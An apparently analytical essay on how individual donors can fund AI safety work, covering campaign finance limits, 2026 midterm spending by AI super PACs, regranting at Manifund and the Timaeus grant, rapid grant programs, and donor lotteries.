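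In 2025–26, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits*. Primary and general elections count separately, so the limit came to $7,000 for most candidates who reached the general election. An individual could also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary PAC and up to $44,300 a year to a national party committee.

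The FEC adjusts the candidate and national party limits for inflation in odd-numbered years, and it has not yet set them for 2027–28. Political Law Briefing (2025) notes that the 2025–26 candidate limits applied retroactively from the day after the 2024 election and expired on November 3, 2026. If the FEC makes the next limits retroactive too, a gift to a 2028 candidate today will count toward the new limit, which will probably be slightly above $3,500.

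| What the money pays for | Private foundation | Individual | Tax treatment for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at a public charity | Yes | Any amount | Deductible, within limits |
| Lobbying by a public charity | Only indirectly, through grants not earmarked for it | Any amount, but the charity's limit applies | A general gift is deductible |
| Research or education by a 501(c)(4) group | Yes, with expenditure responsibility | Any amount | Not deductible |
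| Lobbying by a 501(c)(4) group | No | Any amount | Not deductible |
| Super PAC | No | Any amount | Not deductible |
| Ordinary PAC | No | $5,000 a year | Not deductible |
| Federal candidate | No | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 | Not deductible |

Only US citizens and permanent residents can give to candidates and PACs, which rules out many people who work in AI. Companies with federal contracts can't give either.

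The tax on donated shares depends on who receives them. Suppose an AI company employee has $10,000 of stock that originally cost almost nothing, and would owe 30% tax on the gain if they sold it. A charity can receive the full $10,000, and the employee may also get a deduction. A 501(c)(4) group can generally receive the full $10,000 too, but the employee gets no deduction. Giving to a candidate triggers the tax, so the employee pays $3,000 and has $7,000 left, just enough to give the maximum for the two elections.

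Shares already in a donor-advised fund can't go to candidates or PACs, and they rarely go to 501(c)(4) groups. If Anthropic's employees keep most of their pledged stock in such funds, the coming donations will be usable mainly for research and education, and money for lobbying and elections will be scarcer.

### What rich individuals can still do

These rules apply to foundations, but the people behind them can still give personally. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna promised $20 million to Democratic groups in 2016, which made them the third-largest donors of that election cycle. They gave millions more to PACs over the next two years. Open Philanthropy also had a separate political arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group that works on AI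 policy.

A donor can't assume that the funging rate for a lobbying group is zero just because foundations can't pay for lobbying. Moskovitz could use his own money to replace any small gift to a 501(c)(4) group or a super PAC. If he and other rich donors don't fund a group, the reason is probably reputation or preference, and they could change their minds.

They can't do this for candidates. A campaign that needs $500,000 in direct gifts needs at least 72 people to give the full $7,000 each, and a billionaire can be only one of them. People in politics call these capped gifts "hard money", Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. By September 2026 he thought billionaires had covered most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that some partisan groups, and especially candidates, still needed small donors.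 He said he had no good list of these groups and candidates.

Hard money also goes further than money given to a super PAC. A campaign can use it to pay staff, and TV stations have to charge candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election. Super PACs pay market prices for ads and have to guess what the candidate wants.

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 hard-money donations from Anthropic employees, worth over $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, so about 70 people gave nearly all of the money, and many of them must have supported more than one candidate or group.

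A large donor can still respond indirectly through a super PAC, which might spend less on a candidate whose campaign already has plenty of money. That would offset some of the effect of small gifts, but the super PAC would have to follow the campaign's finances closely to adjust for a single $3,500 gift.

### The 2026 midterms

Two networks did most of the spending on AI policy in the midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. The table uses a post-election Bloomberg report, published by NDTV Profit as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

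| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

The totals are uncertain. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million of spending by AI super PACs. The tracker covers House and Senate seats, so it leaves out, for example, the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's governor's race. It may also leave out spending that Public First includes in its own total.

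The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million unspent, so another $1,000 would probably have had no effect.

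Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group in the Public First network, but barred the group from spending it on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after Transformer asked about the ban on gifts from government contractors. The gift can still free up other money for elections. For example, if Public First Action had planned to spend $5 million of its other money on lobbying and education, it can use Anthropic's gift for that work and spend the $5 million on elections.

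### The Bores campaign

Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. His race is the best test so far of the case for giving to candidates. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman, who was organizing a group to compare political donations, called giving to Bores one of the best opportunities he had ever seen. He urged people to give on the day Bores announced his campaign, because a strong first day can persuade other donors and journalists to take a candidate seriously. He also warned that the gifts would be public and could affect a donor's career.

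Bores was a successful fundraiser. By early 2026, about three-quarters of his donations came from outside New York, many from rich people worried about AI, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The value of a gift to a candidate is the increase in their chance of winning multiplied by how much better they would be than whoever would win instead, so Lasher's position matters. If Lasher turns out to be 80% as useful to AI safety in Congress as Bores would have been, electing Bores would have added only a fifth of his full value. The same gifts would have achieved more in a race against an opponent of regulation.

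The result also shows that another dollar may do little in an expensive race. The two networks alone spent about $23 million on this one. *Coming around to political donations*, by a donor who supported Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress, makes a related point. Flynn lost despite having plenty of money. The donor concluded that finding out early whether voters like a candidate matters more than money, and that having won a local election is a good sign.

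Other safety-minded candidates did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and also received money from Anthropic's employees, won his seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's law. Nobody has shown how much the donations contributed to either victory.

### Moving money from research to lobbying

Some donors argue that individuals should give to 501(c)(4) groups instead of research charities, because foundations already pay for research and companies may ignore safety research unless a law makes them use it. They point out that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

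Gifts to lobbying groups aren't tax-deductible, but losing the deduction costs donors less than many people expect. Suppose a donor with a $5 million income gives $1 million to a research charity. Since 2026, people who itemize deductions cannot deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income, here $25,000, and the deduction saves at most 35% of the rest. The donor saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor as much as giving $658,750 to a lobbying group.

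A dollar to the lobbying group then has to do 1.52 times as much good as a dollar to the research charity. Displacement can lower that requirement. If the research charity's next dollar is worth 1.5 but a large funder displaces most of it, the donation is worth 0.74 per dollar, as in the earlier example. A dollar to the lobbying group then needs to be worth only 1.12, provided nobody reduces their own gifts to the group. If neither donation is displaced, it needs to be worth 2.28.

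For smaller donors the difference is often even smaller. Someone who itemizes, earns $200,000 and gives $1,000 a year to charity gets no deduction, because at that income only giving above $1,000 is deductible. But people who don't itemize can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, so they would lose something by switching.

The comparison with industry lobbying is less convincing, because it shows that the industry spends more but not what another $10,000 would achieve for the other side. Some of the industry's lobbying probably concerns government contracts and tariffs, on which safety groups have no position. The industry also includes Anthropic, which supports stronger rules. Public First has raised tens of millions of dollars since 2025, so political work on AI safety is much less neglected than the $310,000 figure suggests.

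Critics also object to the argument's distinction between lobbying groups and charities, since charities such as Palisade and the PauseAI groups do advocacy too and have also struggled to attract large funders. Lobbying is hard to judge from outside because most of it happens in private. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, has shut down, and even a sympathetic account attributes the closure to some of its hiring decisions as well as funders' high standards.

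Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on politics, has estimated that gifts to candidates and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Most of the reasoning behind such estimates is private, partly because campaigns don't want opponents to read it, so other donors have to trust the adviser or make their own estimates.

*AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* quotes a 2025 list of lobbying groups, one of which wanted individual donors at any amount because they would show a broader base of support. ControlAI, however, recently accepted only gifts of at least $100,000.

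### Too much money for a few groups

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects many AI company employees to spend part of their fortunes on politics, and he thinks this new money could do harm. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups to receive it, and they mostly use the same tactics. He warns that if these groups grow too fast and too visibly, they will provoke opponents and may make politicians avoid AI safety.

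His main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules for advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht worries that other politicians who care about safety will now be afraid to propose compromises. He admits that he liked the bill and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway.

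The midterms support part of his warning, though the clearest backlash was against the industry's money. Leading the Future's attack on Bores mobilized AI safety donors, and Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning by running against the AI industry. Public First also gets much of its money from people in that industry, and voters may not always distinguish its network from Leading the Future's.

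Partisanship is another danger, because a federal law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and so will need support from both parties. Many of the candidates who emphasize AI safety are Democrats, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Public First did back some Republicans, including Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of groups, with different politics and views on compromise. In the displacement formula, *v* could become negative for a network that already has too much money, while a new group with a different approach could be well above the bar. But a new group needs experienced people in Washington, and Leicht says there are few. Until someone starts one, a donor who agrees with him could support candidates who disagree with the main safety groups about tactics. The limit on each gift would stop any one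 donor from dominating those candidates' campaigns.

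## Small grants and what individual donors know

Large funders rarely make grants as small as $5,000 to a student, because checking applicants takes time no matter how little money they request.

### What a review costs

Around 70 of Coefficient Giving's staff work on AI safety. Its $1 billion for 2026 comes to roughly $14 million per person, or $7,000 per hour in a 2,000-hour year. Staff who spend 20 hours reviewing a grant could have used the time to direct about $140,000 to other grants.

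These inputs are rough. Many of the 70 staff work on management, hiring or strategy, and if only half of them investigate grants, the 20 hours displace $280,000 of other grantmaking. The figure is also an average raised by a few huge grants, and it falls by 16% without the $160 million for Resolution.

Suppose a typical Coefficient grant does 1.5 units of good per dollar, and a dollar the staff don't get around to granting does 0.5. Each dollar they grant then adds 1 unit, so 20 hours of their time are worth 140,000 units. A $20,000 grant that takes 20 hours to review has to do 7.5 units of good per dollar to justify the time, 7 more than the money would do ungranted. If the review takes two hours, the grant needs to do only 1.2 units per dollar.

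Actual grant sizes fit this pattern. The average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $26,000 at Manifund, the open platform for public grants. These averages include some small grants, but Manifund (2025) reports that Longview Philanthropy rarely considers anything under $200,000.

Large funders can also pay somebody else to make small grants, as Open Philanthropy did for student groups. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes another program, which funds academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI has little capacity for evaluation, so it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated.

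### What an individual may know

Someone who has worked with an applicant for a year already knows most of what a grant review would find out. In 2023 Joel Becker, who had a Manifund budget to give away, learned that the philosopher Rob Long wanted to study whether AI systems could be conscious. Long needed little more than a desk, some access to AI models and his living costs. He wasn't sure he should ask for the money, and he might never have applied to a large funder. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. According to Manifund, Long founded the research group Eleos AI a year later and has raised more than $2 million.

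Local knowledge can also reveal a project's weaknesses. Hoogland (2026), a co-founder of the research group Timaeus, recommended an Australian project by a former employee. He could vouch that the man was conscientious and good at presenting results. He also knew that the project's first results had attracted very little attention, which he attributed partly to the project's distance from the Bay Area and London.

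Hoogland recommended this project to JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Zhang funded it. Hoogland didn't pay for it himself. A donor who knows something useful about a person can often do more by telling a funder than by giving $1,000, though they can do both.

Sometimes a gift brings a project to a funder's attention. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $8,000 toward a review of the year's AI safety research. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* reports that a Manifund staff member mentioned the project online and Coefficient then paid for the rest.

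### Reasons to doubt it

The people who know an applicant best are often friends, employers or mentors. In its advice on good grants, Manifund said it would rather see Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, fund the people he mentored than the MATS fellowship where he mentored them. His mentees had less money and were less well known to other funders. But a mentor gains when his students succeed, and he may find it awkward to refuse them.

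Disclosing a connection to a grantee helps readers only a little. Two of the four people who recently gave Manifund money to Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed a connection to it, so readers can discount their praise but can't tell by how much.

Individuals also have few projects to compare. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant program received 654 applications and funded 42, or about 6%. Suppose those were the best 42, and a donor knows ten applicants picked at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is among the best 42 is about 48%. If none is, the donor's favorite is still the most impressive applicant the donor knows, so the donor may well give anyway.

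The program's organizers, by contrast, turned down some applicants because they couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest. A donor who knows one applicant well could ask somebody who has read hundreds of applications how that applicant compares.

### Regranting at Manifund

Regranting is meant to combine an individual's knowledge with other people's money. A donor funds a budget, and a regrantor, an expert with a day job in the field, decides how to spend it. Manifund began doing this for AI safety in 2023. Its regrantors can approve a grant alone, and the money can reach the recipient within a week.

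Manifund reports in *Where regrantors give* that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, to 201 projects. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of the grants and about $2 million. About half of those 146 grants were for $5,000 or less.

Manifund wants its regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on regranting. Someone who grants $100,000 a year in 60 hours of work gives away about $1,700 per hour, a quarter of the Coefficient estimate, and so can justify spending time on a $5,000 grant. But regrantors would otherwise spend many of those hours on safety research.

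Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible if the first $100,000 goes to people whom the regrantor knows and large funders don't. But a quarter of the money in Manifund's latest cycle went to two well-known organizations, Forethought ($365,000) and Lightcone ($135,000). Small donors could have found both without a regrantor, though the grants probably displaced little of Good Ventures' money, since it wouldn't fund either organization.

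The smaller grants look more like what Manifund had in mind. They include $600 for a student to present a poster in Tokyo and $2,500 for an early version of Neuronpedia, a tool for looking inside AI models. DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship and said adverse selection was not a concern because he thought other funders had overlooked the fellowship.

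Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so an AI company employee who has put stock into such a fund can't easily use it to support an independent researcher. Manifund is a charity, so it can receive the money, pass it on to the researcher and handle the paperwork. In 2026 it began offering this to people who have at least $50,000 a year to give and want to choose the grants themselves. Donors to the ordinary program pay an extra 5% toward its costs.

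### What the Timaeus grant caused

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In August 2023 four regrantors gave its founders about $143,000 for a six-month project, including $100,000 from Hubinger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that fall, and Coefficient gave $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the organization that received $160 million from Coefficient.

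Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats donations to Timaeus like investments in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting had cost up to then.

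The 20% is fairly modest, since four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus. Other parts of the calculation are too generous. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. Manifund also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stake in a startup each time it sells new shares to raise money. The table assumes that Timaeus sold 20% of itself in each of the three later years.

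| Calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Only the certain $108 million | 36 times | $5.15 million |
| The same, with dilution | 18 times | $2.6 million |

In the last two rows, the grant's value alone no longer covers the cost of the whole regranting program. If Timaeus deserves half of the credit for Resolution, the grant is worth $6.6 million, which covers that cost again.

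But all of these figures measure money raised, and a charity that raises more has not necessarily done more good. Using them to measure the 2023 donors' impact also assumes that Timaeus would have achieved nothing without those donors. The founders had started planning in June 2023. In their Manifund proposal, they wrote that they had no other funding yet but had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed, another grant program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money arrived within months. Hoogland credits Manifund with letting the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

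A few months of work by a small team is worth something, but much less than $7.6 million. The delay would have mattered more if it had also made Resolution start months late, but this seems unlikely. Resolution says it launched in 2026 because AI models had just become good enough to help with theoretical research and because funding for the field was growing. Neither reason depends on when Timaeus began.

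The regrantors may also have helped by explaining their decisions in public. Manifund thinks their comments helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The extra money would otherwise have gone to the fund's other applicants, so the gain is only how much more good Timaeus did with it than they would have.

The grant could still have mattered a great deal if the team would have given up without it. Suppose there was a 5% chance of that, and that Timaeus's $21.6 million share of Resolution's guaranteed money does 20% more good than whatever Coefficient would have funded instead. The expected gain is 5% of 20% of $21.6 million, or $216,000. That is about 1.5 times the cost of the grant, before counting the earlier start. Both percentages are guesses, but the chance of the team giving up would have to be much higher for the return to get near 18 times the cost.

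Later events suggest that Timaeus was fairly robust. It asked Manifund's donors for another $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. It never did one of the projects, someone else independently completed work similar to a second, and the other two changed a good deal but contributed to published papers. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient and the British government's AI Security Institute covered the rest of its costs, and Timaeus kept growing. But it had a track record by then, so this is weaker evidence about how robust it was in the summer of 2023.

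### The grants that led nowhere

Manifund chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how its grants turned out. The six successes on its list of best early grants received about $740,000 in total, or 15% of the money regranted so far. Five of the six were the top five in a ranking that Manifund asked an AI model to make. Manifund acknowledges that one of the six, the testing group Apollo Research, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of the other projects, and many of them are too recent to judge.

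Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of the people the fund supported in its early rounds and judged that 30% to 40% of the grants had succeeded. He found this disappointing, although he thought it might be about right for a funder that takes risks. He worked mostly alone and from public information, so he may have missed successes and failures that were never made public. Applicants who had done the same kind of work before seemed to do better, and a former colleague is well placed to know about that experience.

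Successes in that sense are far more common than projects that turn out as well as Timaeus. If one project in 201 does that well, a donor who backs ten has about a 5% chance of funding one. Someone who makes a few small grants a year should therefore judge them by the value of an ordinary success.

If large funders repaid early donors, those donors could fund more projects. Suppose a small donor gives a project $50,000, and Coefficient later grants $500,000, of which $50,000 repays the donor. The project has gained several months, and the donor can give the same money again. A donor who expects Coefficient to fund a project would then have a reason to fund it now instead of waiting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar with its "speculation grants."

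### Rapid grants in 2026

Some organizations now make small grants in large numbers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, began with 77 grants totaling just over $50,000, mostly for its students' computing time. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* now lists 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, averaging about $3,200, as well as $5.3 million for 84 people moving into the field full time, $1.5 million for 19 new projects and $803,000 for 11 journalists and other media creators. The total is $11.9 million, about three times the mid-2026 estimate of what BlueDot would give this year, though some of it went to biosecurity.

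BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* describes grants of up to $20,000, with a 15-minute application and a decision in about five days. At 20 hours each, the 1,359 reviews would have taken one person more than 13 years of full-time work, so BlueDot must be deciding much faster. It can do this partly because it knows many of the applicants. Its students and teachers, and people active in the field, are more likely to get a grant.

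The platform grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round in June 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most applications are public, and anyone can comment on them (Brooks 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*). The organizers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or the most famous names. Brooks replied that his team considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. All three reviewers are also Manifund regrantors, so an applicant Manifund has turned down may not get a fresh opinion.

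The new programs probably close more of the gap for small donors than Coefficient's faster decisions do. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, but a $10,000 grant is still a poor use of its staff's time. Even a 20-hour review cut to 10 hours would displace $70,000 of other grantmaking, and the staff have used the time they save to make bigger grants. More than half of the AI safety and biosecurity grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made were made this year.

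Suppose a donor wants to give a friend $2,000 for computing time. If BlueDot would have approved the same request within a week, the gift saves BlueDot $2,000 and the funging rate is close to 1. Someone answering questions about the grantmaking.ai round thought there was already more money than great applicants. The donor should therefore suggest that the friend apply for a grant first, and perhaps offer to write a reference.

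Some people can't use these programs. BlueDot doesn't send money to certain countries, including India and China, and its rapid grants can't pay for party-political campaigning. Others, like Long in 2023, don't think their idea is worth an application. A donor who knows such a person can often still help with a few thousand dollars, after checking the rules on sending money abroad.

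## Donor lotteries

A donor with $5,000 can't reasonably spend 40 hours looking for the best use of it. In a donor lottery, several donors pay into a pool, a random draw picks one of them, and the winner recommends where the whole pool should go. Each donor's chance of winning equals their share of the pool.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a donor puts $5,000 into a pool of $100,000. The donor has a 5% chance of directing the full $100,000 and a 95% chance of directing nothing, and so still directs $5,000 on average. Only the winner needs to do any research. If that takes 40 hours, the donor spends 2 hours on average, and the research guides twenty times as much money.

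If the donor's time is worth $50 an hour, 40 hours of research cost $2,000. Research on a $5,000 gift is then worthwhile only if it makes the money do 40% more good, while a 2% improvement is enough for a $100,000 gift.

On average, participants don't subsidize one another's favorite causes. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a 90% chance of sending their $10,000 to someone else's choice and a 10% chance of sending the others' $90,000 to their own, so the expected loss and gain are both $9,000.

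The gain can be larger for someone who would otherwise support a nonprofit that already has a large funder. In the earlier example, a partly displaced dollar was worth 0.74, so a $5,000 gift did 3,700 units of good. If winning would lead the donor to an overlooked project worth 1.5 per dollar, entering the lottery is worth 7,500 units. If the winner would find such a project only half the time and otherwise give to the usual nonprofit, entering is worth 5,600 units.

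### The argument from 2016

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who also consulted for Open Philanthropy, described the idea in 2016. He argued that small donors can do at least as well as Open Philanthropy by letting it displace their gifts, and that with lotteries they should aim to do better. A winner could read more, hire help and invite proposals. Charities and experts could justify spending more time with a larger donor, and $100,000 could pay for a new position that $1,000 could not.

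Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed to run the first lottery through his donor-advised fund. He thought that extra thinking was by far the most important advantage of scaling up from $1,000 to $100,000. In *Donor lottery details*, Christiano (2017) expected the winner to make a materially better decision than the same person would have made with a small gift.

The argument assumes that the twentieth $5,000 does about as much good as the first, which may not be true for a small recipient. In the earlier model, where each 1% added to a charity's income does the same amount of good, a 10% chance of $100,000 is worth only 60% as much as a certain $10,000 to a charity with a $50,000 budget, but 99% as much to one with a $4 million budget. Shulman recommended pools of $50,000 to $500,000. He thought lotteries suited donors who gave to large causes, but not people who knew of a small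 local project or provided much of the money in a small field.

Participants also have to trust whoever runs the lottery. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund can legally ignore a recommendation, so the first lottery relied on Christiano's reputation and the honor system. One reader liked the idea but stayed out because he knew none of the people involved and didn't think investigating them was worth his time.

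The argument also assumes that donors lose little by missing practice at choosing where to give. Shulman acknowledged this drawback and suggested giving a smaller amount directly as well.

### How the lotteries ran

Eighteen people put $45,650 into the first lottery, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Each received a range of numbers in proportion to their gift. A US government institute publishes a random sequence every minute, and Christiano announced that the winning number would come from the one published at noon Pacific time on January 15, 2017. This let anyone check the result, which nobody could have known in advance.

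His fund accepted only contributions of at least $5,000, so smaller donors instead gave to charities he already planned to support. By agreement, he cut his own gifts to those charities by the same amounts (funging at a rate of 1) and left that money in the fund for the lottery.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) took over the next lottery, and Christiano guaranteed a $100,000 pool. A guarantor works like a participant who buys all the unsold tickets. If donors enter with $60,000, the guarantor has a 40% chance of winning their money and a 60% chance of having to add $40,000 to the pool. *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* explains that if donors enter with $150,000, they fill the first $100,000 pool and the guarantor is needed only for a second one. According to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*, Shulman guaranteed the 2019–20 pools with discretionary funds he held at the Centre.

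| Winter | Pools on offer |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | $45,650 |
| 2017–18 | $100,000 |
| 2018–19 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2019–20 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2020–21 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| 2021–22 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| 2022–23 | Up to $2 million |
| 2023–24 | $100,000 |
| 2024–25 | $200,000 |

The pools shrank after 2023 because the guarantor withdrew. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, had taken over the lottery by then. It said the guarantor's reasons had nothing to do with the lottery.

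The last draw took place on January 29, 2025. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) announced a $200,000 pot, and 21 donors entered with $108,578 in total. The guarantor covered the rest and so had a 46% chance of winning, but an anonymous donor won.

Giving What We Can ended its donor lottery program in April 2025 so that its staff could concentrate on pledges. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) lists 16 lotteries with $4.7 million in winnings since 2018. The organization was talking to EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking over the program, but when somebody asked in December 2025 whether there would be another lottery, the only suggestion was that donors could organize one themselves. Nobody seems to have run a public lottery in 2026.

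### What the winners did

Timothy Telleen-Lawton put $5,050 into the first lottery, which gave him an 11% chance of winning, and he won. He writes in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that he would otherwise have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew. With about $46,000 to give, he instead looked for projects that would act differently because of his money.

In 2017 Telleen-Lawton gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, the largest gift it had received. The association had been run entirely by volunteers, and the money let it pay one full-time person. It went on to co-organize a summer school on AI alignment and an AI safety research program. Based on conversations with one of its leaders, Telleen-Lawton believes hiring would otherwise have taken at least eight more months. The association then raised money from larger funders, so, as with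 Timaeus, his gift probably let it hire sooner rather than making all its later work possible.

In the spring of 2020, the remaining $23,500 went to Epidemic Forecasting, a project to help governments respond to Covid-19. The project needed to decide quickly how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he thought the usual funders might take too long.

He needed more than three years to give the money away. Once he had a larger sum, he was no longer satisfied with well-known organizations that seemed to be getting what they needed from Open Philanthropy. He says his biggest mistake was probably not telling people he was looking for projects. He also left much of the money poorly invested, which cost at least $5,000. Even so, he came away thinking donors with five or six figures to give have a larger role than he had expected, at least if they live among people who hear about projects early,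 as he did in the Bay Area.

Adam Gleave won the second lottery. In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) explains his choices to help other donors, since several of the organizations he supported still needed money. He also published the metrics he planned to use to judge his grants. One grant went to ALLFED, a young organization that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a trader, won the $500,000 pool in January 2019. His *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020) describes two grants to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He had first looked for young organizations like ALLFED, but found the early results somewhat disappointing. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* covers the later grants he recommended in May and June 2020 for neglected responses to Covid-19.

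These are the winners' own accounts, and winners who are pleased with their grants are probably more likely to write about them. When Telleen-Lawton published his, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize winners for August 2020* noted that it was only the second time a winner had done so.

The delays would do more harm in AI safety. If a dollar loses 20% of its value each year because the important decisions are approaching, a donation made three years later has to be almost twice as good to make up for the delay. A winner who plans to support AI safety should probably set a deadline of a few months and give any money left after that to a fund.

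### Objections

Deere and Vollmer (2020), in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, argue that extra thinking time is more likely to improve a decision than to make it worse. In the comments, one reader accepted that entering could be good for the individual but doubted that it improved donations overall, because one winner might choose worse than many donors deciding separately.

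If twenty donors contribute equally to a lottery and each would choose better after 40 hours of research than after two, then a winner who spends 40 hours will on average choose better than the twenty would have separately after two hours each, because each is equally likely to win. This argument fails when donors know about different small projects. If each donor knows a different student who needs $5,000, the twenty could support twenty students separately, but the winner may know only one of them, who has no use for the full $100,000.

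Lotteries also concentrate learning in the winner. Twenty donors who each spend two hours on a gift do as much research in total as one lottery winner who spends 40, but under the lottery the other nineteen get no practice. The field also tries fewer things and draws on fewer points of view. EA Funds, which ran the lottery before Giving What We Can, advised donors to keep making some gifts directly, and to enter only if they or somebody they trusted would probably put in the extra time after winning.

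Twenty gifts show a nonprofit and its other funders that twenty people thought it deserved support, whereas one grant from a lottery winner shows them only one person's judgment. A detailed public report like Gleave's can make up for this, but an anonymous winner may never write one. The public support test is less of a worry, because the money comes through a public charity.

The name "donor lottery" makes the idea sound like gambling, and someone who loses has to explain why their $5,000 went to a cause that a stranger chose. One skeptic said they would regret entering if the winner turned out to be careless, even if the odds had been fair. Defenders reply that other people's choices don't change the average amount a donor directs. That is true, but a participant who would fund something harmful could do more damage with a larger sum. The practice has a precedent in the Long Now Foundation,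 which since 2002 has let people bet on future events, with the stakes going to a charity the winner picks.

The most obvious alternative to a lottery is to give to a fund, whose manager already has the time and the contacts. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* says the organization often recommends this, but that choosing a fund is also difficult. A lottery winner can still give everything to a fund after comparing several, a comparison that someone with $5,000 has little reason to make. One defender of funds worried that winners would want to do something of their own instead. None of the three winners above seems to have given most of the money to a fund, so the worry may be justified.

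### A lottery winner next to Coefficient Giving

A winner who spends 40 hours deciding where to give $200,000 allocates $5,000 per hour, compared with the rough estimate of $7,000 for Coefficient's staff. The winner therefore spends more time per dollar. But 40 hours is only enough to look closely at perhaps four organizations, and the winner may start with no knowledge of the field. Coefficient's grantmakers can compare an applicant with hundreds of others and already know many of the people involved.

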